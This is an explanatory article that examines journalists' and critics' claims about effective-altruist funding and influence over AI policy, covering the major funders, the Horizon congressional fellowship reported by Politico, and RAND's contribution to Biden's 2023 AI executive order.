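# Maps of effective-altruist influence over AI policy: what journalists and critics claimed and what held up

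## The funders, the movement and what an influence map can show

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. It began around 2009 with charity for the world's poorest people, and a large part of it has since turned to the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2023, reporters, newsletter writers, academics and advocacy groups have published influence maps of the movement, which are lists, diagrams or narratives that link people and organisations by money, jobs, boards or ideas to show who shapes AI policy. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. To judge such a map, readers need to know who the groups are and who funds what, and they need a rule for how much a link between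 two names can prove.

### The movement and its neighbours

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The classic purchase was a mosquito net, which costs little and can save a life. Some followers applied the same reasoning to their careers and chose "earning to give", taking a lucrative job in order to donate the pay. *Frequently asked questions and common objections*, on the movement's own website, describes effective altruism as both a philosophy and a community of people who act on it. A person can hold the philosophy without joining the community, and can take a grant from the community's funders without doing either.

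Effective altruism turned towards AI largely through longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future, including from human extinction, is a leading moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some present choices determine whether they will live at all. A small cut in the chance of extinction can therefore outweigh relieving a great deal of suffering today. Longtermists rank engineered pandemics and AI among the greatest extinction risks. By 2022, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, the view had moved from the fringes of the movement to the forefront.

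But many effective altruists are not longtermists. The forum post *EA is more than longtermism* used Open Philanthropy's grants as a proxy for the movement because that funder supplied about 60% of the movement's money in 2021. Most of Open Philanthropy's spending since 2012 had gone to global health. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years also don't need longtermism to worry about them, since those systems could harm people already alive.

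The rationalist community is distinct from effective altruism, but many people belong to both. It grew up around blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, and its members share an interest in reasoning well and avoiding cognitive biases, but not necessarily in charity. The community's boundaries are unclear, and its members argue about them.

AI safety is a field of work rather than a movement. Its purpose is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and many people who work on it are not effective altruists. Even more people share the underlying worry. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate or higher.

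Many effective altruists went to work at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed the 10% pledge, according to a Financial Times count cited in Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. Yet neither of the Amodei siblings who run Anthropic has identified as an effective altruist, as Scribner notes. AI companies also have revenue to protect, unlike charities that want AI development to slow down. The easiest mistake to make with an influence map is to conflate all these groups and use facts about some as charges against the rest.

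### The funders

The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and announced that it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Moskovitz and Tuna still supply most of the money, but other donors contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

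Coefficient Giving's AI budget has grown very fast. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing people and organisations into the field. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The total therefore doesn't measure what the funder spends on persuading governments, although it has also hired a new head of AI policy work in Washington. Commitments also run ahead of spending. For example, a $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI covers three years. The funder supports other causes too, and GiveWell expects $175 million from it in 2026 for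 the global health programmes GiveWell recommends.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a much smaller funder. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024. Part of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of evaluators to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn then sets how much to defer to each evaluator, and software calculates the grants from both sets of numbers.

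The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million for 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share at about $29 million. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. For 2026, the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million.

The FTX Future Fund still appears on maps of influence, although it no longer makes grants. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the movement's best-known donor, launched it in February 2022 with plans to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that it had awarded $160 million by September. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's leaders resigned together, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.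 Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity over the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, paid the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. It also announced in *EV updates* that it would turn those projects into separate legal entities, so a map that shows them as one organization may be out of date.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, both receives and makes grants. It reports in *Finances* that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The institute says he has no part in its decisions. Tallinn holds one of its five board seats. The institute refuses money from AI companies.

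According to the Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements*, $45.2 million of its 2025 income came from a related body, the Lightcone Foundation, on whose board the institute's executive director sits. Adding up what every organisation in the network gave away would count some money twice, because much of the $26.7 million the institute gave away came from the foundation's $45.2 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $1.3 million in Tallinn's 2025 round, is a separate organisation from the Lightcone Foundation.

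### How money can reach policy

Grants to think tanks are the most visible channel. The recommended grants in Tallinn's 2025 round included about $1 million for a technology and security centre at RAND, a large American research institution, and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. Nearly every grant on the list is for "general support" rather than a particular paper or proposal. Recipients are therefore free to decide how to use the money, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which work it paid for.

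A fellowship programme pays a specialist's salary for a year or so in a legislator's office, an agency or a think tank, so the host gets expertise without having to budget for it. Lobbying means asking lawmakers directly to pass or block legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, was due to receive $772,000 in the same round.

One well-documented early case of election spending is from 2022, when a political action committee that Bankman-Fried had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for an Oregon seat in Congress. MIT Technology Review reported that local voters found the sheer number of television advertisements suspicious, and Flynn lost.

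Media grants pay for journalism or for training journalists. Tallinn's round listed $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Bankman-Fried's family foundation promised the newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics. Funders outside effective altruism make similar grants. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists one to the Pulitzer Center for equipping reporters to cover AI. Such grants are therefore poor evidence that effective-altruist funders use an unusual method, whatever they may show about a particular newsroom.

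### Four steps from a tie to a plan

The phrase "EA influence over AI policy" can carry four separate claims, and they need different evidence.

| Step | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tie exists | A grant record, job history, board list or event programme that names both parties |
| 2 | Money or people flowed along it | Proof of payment, or of a post someone took up, with amounts and dates |
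| 3 | It changed a decision | Good reason to think the decision-maker would otherwise have chosen differently |
| 4 | Several parties acted on a shared plan | Messages, minutes, contracts or testimony in which they agree on what to do |

Public records settle most arguments about who had ties to whom, but fewer about what money moved between them. The FTX Future Fund offered $7.5 million to the statistics site Our World in Data, and a map built from the fund's announcements would include that grant. But the site's trustees turned it down after their own checks, its director told Kahn, and no money moved. ProPublica received the first instalment of its $5 million grant before FTX's collapse, and then heard that the rest was on hold.

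Influence is much harder to show, because it depends on what the official would have decided without the tie. Flynn lost the nomination despite heavy spending in support of his campaign. Usually the funder gets the outcome it wanted, and the difficulty is establishing why. Funders choose people who already agree with them, so a grantee who argues for AI regulation after receiving a grant may have argued for it before. Useful evidence would be an earlier draft of the bill, an account from someone in the room, a change of position that follows the grant, or a comparison with similar offices that had no funded adviser.

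This cuts both ways, since money can have influence without changing any grantee's mind. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders "either consciously or unconsciously select for the ideas that most resonate" with them. If that is right, every grantee can be perfectly sincere while the range of views that reaches a minister still narrows. The test is then whether the minister would have heard the argument, or a rival one, without the funding. (On a map, incidentally, Kemp would have a line to Tallinn. It would tell nobody that he is a critic.)

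Coordination requires a shared plan, and similar behaviour is weak evidence of one. Twenty organisations may condemn the same bill on the same morning because they read it the night before and hold similar views. A plan leaves other traces, such as a circulated draft, an agreed date or a division of tasks. Plans can fail, so organisations can coordinate without having any influence. Coordination isn't necessarily improper either. Trade associations and charities often form open coalitions, and a complaint against a hidden one has to rest on what its members concealed.

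### Twenty grants and 190 lines

An influence map can imply more than its evidence supports. In an invented example, a funder gives one grant to each of 20 groups, which work on different things and have never exchanged messages with one another. An accurate diagram would have 20 lines, each running from the funder to one group.

If someone now leaves the funder out of the picture and draws a line between any two groups that share a funder, each of the 20 groups connects to the 19 others. That makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 lines, halved because 20 × 19 counts every pair twice. The map now looks like a tightly organised network, although it is based on only 20 payments to groups that have never spoken to one another.

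The gap widens as groups are added, because the number of grants grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the number of lines grows roughly with its square. Forty groups would give 40 grants and 780 lines. Tallinn's 2025 round listed more than 80 recipients, enough for over 3,000 lines by the same method. One of those lines would connect RAND to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

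Each of the 190 lines is an inference from two grants, not a tie in its own right, and it passes none of the four steps as a claim about the pair. A shared funder can still matter. It may invite its grantees to the same meetings, or they may all avoid saying what would annoy it. The second possibility depends on how much of each group's income comes from the funder, and the lines look the same whether that share is 2% or 90%. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue and support in 2025, which is a stronger sign of dependence than any number of lines to other grantees.

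## Politico's 2023 report on funded fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is an early and much-repeated map of effective-altruist influence. Brendan Bordelon published it on 13 October 2023, when Congress was debating how to regulate AI. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists and helps them find posts with policymakers for a year or two. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022.

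Bordelon and the critics he quoted inferred that the fellows were helping to write AI law and tilting it towards the risk of human extinction. They also inferred that a favourite proposal in these circles, a government licence for companies that build advanced AI, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. The basic facts mostly match the funder's own pages, but the inferences are much less well supported.

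### Where the fellows worked

Open Philanthropy had published the names, biographies and placements of its first 15 fellows in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Ten of the 15 worked on AI and five on biosecurity. A second cohort followed in 2023, so "more than a dozen" is believable as the total number of fellows. It was not the number in Congress, where Politico identified six offices and committees with a current or former fellow.

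But four of the six placements were with senators leading work on AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had picked Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation with him, and all three had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime with Senator Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The funder's 2022 list confirms the placement with Heinrich, and the other three rest on Politico's reporting. None of the offices disputed having a fellow, but their replies differed a good deal.

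| Office | Fellow's field | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Rounds | AI | No reply |
| Young | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy and mostly supports Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
| Blumenthal | AI | The senator makes his own decisions; no answer on whether the fellow worked on licensing |
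| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's own AI priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time |

Two of the six therefore fit the story poorly. Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist. The Commerce fellow spent most of their time on the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidises American chipmaking and research, although it has some AI research provisions. Bordelon included both replies well down the article.

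Four days after Politico's report, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", and left out the offices' replies. A later Politico feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described "scores of tech-funded EAs" spreading across Washington. That phrase conflates taking a Horizon salary with being an effective altruist. Three of the first 15 fellows' biographies mention research institutes with roots in effective altruism or the study of extinction risk. Another belongs to a former organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the civil-society groups that Politico presented as the counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network.

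### "Effectively created"

The funding claim is accurate. Open Philanthropy recorded an award of $2,869,940 in January 2022 for that year's cohort, or about $191,000 per fellow. The money covered grants to the fellows and some of their hosts, plus the cost of running the programme.

"Effectively created" is also fair, if a little blunt. The programme began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship and took its first applications in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before Congress had a licensing bill to debate. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the funder until they could set up their own legal entity. He said that even then the funder played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, gave a matching account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's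 *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project, which he ran independently.

That account is in some tension with a rule on Open Philanthropy's original programme page, which allowed a second term only if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. A fellow who wanted another year therefore had some reason to keep the funder happy, whether or not it ever used its veto.

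David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, saw an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only looked independent. His criticism is hard to defend for the first cohort, because the programme carried the funder's name and anyone could look up the fellows and the grant.

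Skaggs had a better case by October 2023. The fellows were now called Horizon fellows, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on them since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings have since largely answered that question. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from those filings, lists $11.98 million in grants to Horizon for 2023. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.84 million of that, or 99%. The data excludes gifts from individuals, so the true share may be lower. Still, Horizon depended far more on one couple than readers could have learned from Levine or Zwetsloot.

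### Whether anyone screened for beliefs

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon had found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests.

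A public call for applications from the same summer is harder to reconcile with the denial. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) lists what the organisers would look for besides the right level of seniority: first "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks", then fit for policy work, then technical expertise. The call was for placements starting in 2023, so it probably recruited many of the fellows who were in their placements when the spokesmen issued their denials.

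The denial can still be literally true, because someone could meet the criterion by thinking that AI and pandemics deserve more of the government's attention, without believing that either is likely to kill everyone. But "we don't screen for beliefs" left readers thinking that the funder's priorities played no part in selection, when the written criterion reflected them. The assessors may not have applied that criterion strictly. The first cohort included a fellow who had worked on measures of algorithmic fairness, and some fellows later published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

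### From a desk in the Senate to a bill

Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence was that Open Philanthropy's web page listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's tasks, and that photographs showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023.

The phrase is real, but it comes from a general job description that also covers research, preparing for hearings and building coalitions, and that would fit most legislative staff. The photographs show two fellows in an important room. Neither the job description nor the photographs identify a clause that a fellow wrote or a senator who changed position after a fellow arrived.

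Fellows could have ended up with all three of Schumer's partners through the matching process, without anyone planning it. In the first round, congressional fellows trained for three weeks in Washington and then had three weeks to interview with offices. The programme made introductions, and each office decided whom to accept. Such fellows were in high demand. According to Open Philanthropy's page, TechCongress, an older fellowship for technologists, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. A fellow who cares about AI policy and has several offers will tend to pick an office that is writing it. Zwetsloot said that Horizon doesn't direct fellows to particular offices.

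The charge is strongest for Blumenthal's office, where a fellow who had just left OpenAI was working while the senator planned to license AI companies. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow helped with the plan. Hawley co-wrote the plan, and Politico reported no Horizon fellow in his office. Nobody has established what Blumenthal would have proposed without the fellow.

Rounds is a useful case on the other side. By December 2023 he had one AI staffer funded by Open Philanthropy and another funded partly by AI companies. That month, as *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported, he told journalists that he was unwilling to put significant brakes on American AI companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. He also said that the thought of a biological war, with AI speeding up the design of new agents, kept him up at night. If his Horizon fellow had any effect, it may have been on what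 he worried about rather than on what he was prepared to regulate. (He may also have worried about it already.)

Most of the critics Politico quoted feared that kind of influence over which problems get attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the September forum, thought a fixation on extinction would lead lawmakers to the wrong rules and away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress might make only one serious attempt to regulate AI before moving on. If so, time spent on one risk would leave less for the others. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy also funds people who don't particularly share its concern with catastrophe.

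Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that tech-funded groups pressed him about existential threats and that very few asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. He had just encountered a researcher from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has nothing to do with Horizon's placements. Others quoted in the feature doubted that the message was persuading policymakers. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the movement's people were "having trouble getting through" because they asked for huge things instead of modest ones. An anonymous biosecurity researcher thought that scary talk could win over a policymaker for two meetings, but that the effect faded unless somebody brought a practical proposal.

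The most direct account in Politico's coverage of money changing someone's work came from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher. She claimed that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pushed staff to frame issues as catastrophic in order to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre, which hosted two of the first 15 fellows, answered that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. Connell's account deserves some weight because she worked there, but it describes pressure at a centre that needs further grants, not pressure on fellows who answer to a senator.

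Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised an objection that applies even if none of this is proven. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where the funder stands to gain. Conflict-of-interest rules generally work this way. A judge has to step aside from cases involving a company whose shares he owns, even if the shares would not have swayed the verdict. Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals and that its fellows held diverse views, which addresses Horizon's intentions but does not answer Stretton's objection.

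However, Stretton weakened his case when he described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, so that description depends on its links with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The links to OpenAI are real but give little reason to expect a financial motive. Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in 2017, which Levine described as a grant for safety work, not an investment. A year earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. That investment gave Moskovitz no financial interest in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana.

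Anthropic had much closer ties to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

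Levine called it "misguided" to suppose that money motivated the funder or its grantees, and said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake to a nonprofit vehicle. These are reasonable answers to an accusation of greed, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. A donor can want a company to win because he thinks it is the safest one, and would then favour rules that help it even if he expected no profit. Karnofsky's case is simpler, because most conflict-of-interest rules treat a spouse's interests as one's own.

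### Who would have gained from licensing

Raji argued that a licensing regime would further entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine held that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on large companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt start-ups and independent researchers with less dangerous systems.

Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, and that only developers of the largest models need one. A company spending $5 billion a year would spend 0.2% of its budget on the licence. A small firm below the threshold would pay nothing, as Levine said. But a challenger with $50 million that wants to build a model above the threshold would have to spend a fifth of its budget before it could compete, and it might have to wait for an official's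 approval. Raji is therefore right about firms that might have threatened the leaders. The effect on competition depends on where lawmakers put the threshold, how much a licence costs and how fast the regulator works.

The two companies also did not both support licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A company can profit from a rule that its co-founder dislikes, and Anthropic declined to comment on the record. But if Open Philanthropy's circle had promoted licensing for the companies' benefit, Anthropic should have been the more enthusiastic company, because its ties to the circle were closer. Clark's statement is evidence against that theory. The circle did include supporters of licensing, among them researchers at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded,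 but they had an obvious reason of their own to support it, because they thought advanced AI was dangerous.

Congress never enacted Blumenthal and Hawley's framework for licensing advanced AI, so there are no results to settle the dispute over who would benefit from it. The lack of a federal licence also makes "took over Washington" look exaggerated, since the network's critics had named licensing as the policy to watch.

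### The fellows that technology companies paid for

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), published seven weeks after the first article, reported on a second group of AI fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has funded science fellows in government for 50 years, had placed six AI specialists in Senate offices that October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme to the head of AAAS in July and then asked friends at the companies to contribute. AAAS said that the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows.

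Two of the six worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, which makes it harder to attribute either senator's views to one funder. The arrangement is also a much better example of what Stretton had described in October, because AI companies were helping to pay for staff in the offices that were deciding how to regulate them. Stretton objected again, comparing it to big banks funding staff on the Banking Committee.

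Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the programme. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of the nonprofit's grants, also lists $240,000 for TechCongress and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, which funds technology staff in government too. A mapmaker could draw these grants as more lines of influence, but they could as easily serve Horizon's stated purpose of getting more technical people into government, including people it didn't choose.

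Outside-funded fellows were common in Washington long before Open Philanthropy began funding them. In 2023, AAAS placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and the agencies, compared with 15 in Open Philanthropy's first cohort. Reporters who present the practice itself as sinister have to explain why it is sinister only in this case. Congress would also have been open to outside influence without the fellows. Travis Moore founded TechCongress because, as a congressional aide working on a cybersecurity bill, he could find nobody in Congress to answer his technical questions and had to ask a big technology company. Getting those answers from a fellow funded by a philanthropist may well be better than getting them from a company.

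Outside funding of congressional fellows may be a bad practice even though it is common, and Horizon differs from its older peers in important ways. TechCongress, which started with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had stopped taking corporate donations by 2023. Moore recruits people with a general interest in technology and considers it a red flag when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Horizon recruits largely for AI and biosecurity, the two fields that matter most to its largest known donor. Together, the two articles are a good argument for Congress to pay for its own experts, which an aide to Senator Ron Wyden and Zwetsloot himself both said they would prefer.

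### Horizon since the article

The fellowship has grown steadily but is still not large. Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows in Congress, think tanks and agencies since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives 130 placed on Capitol Hill alone, of whom 35 were working as congressional staff. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones in 2025, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also hosted some.

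Horizon's funding has become larger and harder to trace. Grantable's data shows $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. About 40% came from Good Ventures and an Open Philanthropy fund. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, such as those at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Donors to these funds recommend where the money should go, but the tax filings name the fund rather than the donor. Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore have supplied between about 40% and 98% of the recorded grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy correctly named the Maurice Amado Foundation as another of Horizon's supporters, but the foundation gave only $25,000 over two years.

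Horizon said over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 cohort. An earlier assessment by Founders Pledge, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that all alumni up to then had done so. Critics read this as influence that outlasts the fellowship. But the programme selects people who want policy careers, so the figures don't show how many would have taken such jobs anyway. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, thought it was too early to judge the effect, though the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had played a meaningful part in their decision to enter public service.

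The Washington Examiner's article extended the 2023 story to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and Banks's office did not respond. As with Blumenthal, the public record shows only that the same office hosted a fellow and introduced a bill. The article also reused Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry inserting its staffers into Congress, although the GAIN AI Act would restrict whom Nvidia, the industry's main chip supplier, could sell to first.

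## Claims that funded experts wrote government policy in Washington and London

Critics of the Horizon fellows never identified a clause that a fellow had written. In Politico's next major report, in December 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported that more senior people, staff at RAND, had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Other critics argued that effective-altruist donors were paying for staff on loan to the federal government, and that the movement had taken over British AI policy. The RAND story is largely true, though some people exaggerated it when they repeated it. The evidence for the other two claims is weaker.

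### What RAND did

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. The argument about RAND concerns section 4, which required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government.

In a September 2024 letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz summarised Bordelon's findings. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4 of the executive order. Cruz wrote that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had openly acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND therefore accepted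 that it had taken part but disputed how much it had done. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. He had already told Politico in October that RAND's "strict guidelines" prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

Think tanks often send drafts to governments, so in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) asked Bordelon what was wrong with Matheny and Alstott's think tank doing it. Bordelon answered that it wasn't necessarily uncommon for people to move, as they had, from the White House to a think tank that still advises it. He objected to their links with an ideological movement close to the leading AI companies.

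The grants do little to explain the two men's views. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. In Senate testimony on 8 March, before either grant, Matheny (2023) listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the threats from AI. Alstott had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence agencies. Their access to the White House is also easy to explain without the grants, because they had recently worked there.

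Matheny could spend both grants at his own discretion, and drafting rules takes staff time, so the money may have let RAND send the White House more text, and sooner, than it otherwise could have. Testing this would require knowing whose time the grants paid for. Cruz's letter requested roughly that information, asking for a list of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order and of everyone who had also received pay from another organisation for their work at RAND.

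Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees also raised concerns about the institution's AI work. He told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy usually attached few conditions beyond naming an area to focus on. He thought the harm came from the amount of money, which discouraged people who doubted the extinction argument from criticising it on the record. This could happen without anyone giving an instruction, and it is hard to check because the people who could confirm it won't speak publicly.

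### Alstott's six proposals and the order's text

Cruz went further in his letter than Politico had, writing that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official, Alstott, made them in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before the order. Readers can check Cruz's claim by comparing the testimony with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

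| Alstott's proposal | What the order did | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs huge computations on them | Made owners report the clusters' existence, location and power; told the Commerce Department to propose rules on reporting foreign customers' large training runs | Partly adopted |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations against theft | Made developers above the same threshold report what protection they use | Same threshold, weaker duty |
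| Have independent assessors review these models, with unsafe ones held back | Made developers report the results of relevant safety tests | Much weaker |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No equivalent in the reporting rules | Missing |
| Make sellers of synthetic genetic material and of the machines that produce it check their customers | Set up a framework to encourage sellers of the material to screen orders and customers | Partly adopted |
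| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Told agencies that fund life-science research to make recipients buy from sellers who follow the framework | Partly adopted |

The order covered five of the six subjects, not all six as claimed, and it usually replaced a requirement to do something with a requirement to report it or with a condition on federal funding. In the third row, for example, Alstott's plan would have allowed a model that failed its review to be kept off the market. Under the order, if a company's tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to tell the government and describe what it had done about it. Section 4 created no licence and gave officials no power to stop a release.

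The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the best evidence in the text of a common source. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and Alstott described it as several times more than any earlier system had needed. Two people can choose the same round number independently, but Alstott used this one in his testimony, and his institution was sending drafts to the White House. The match doesn't show who had the idea first, because Alstott testified while officials were writing the order and may have known from former colleagues what they were considering.

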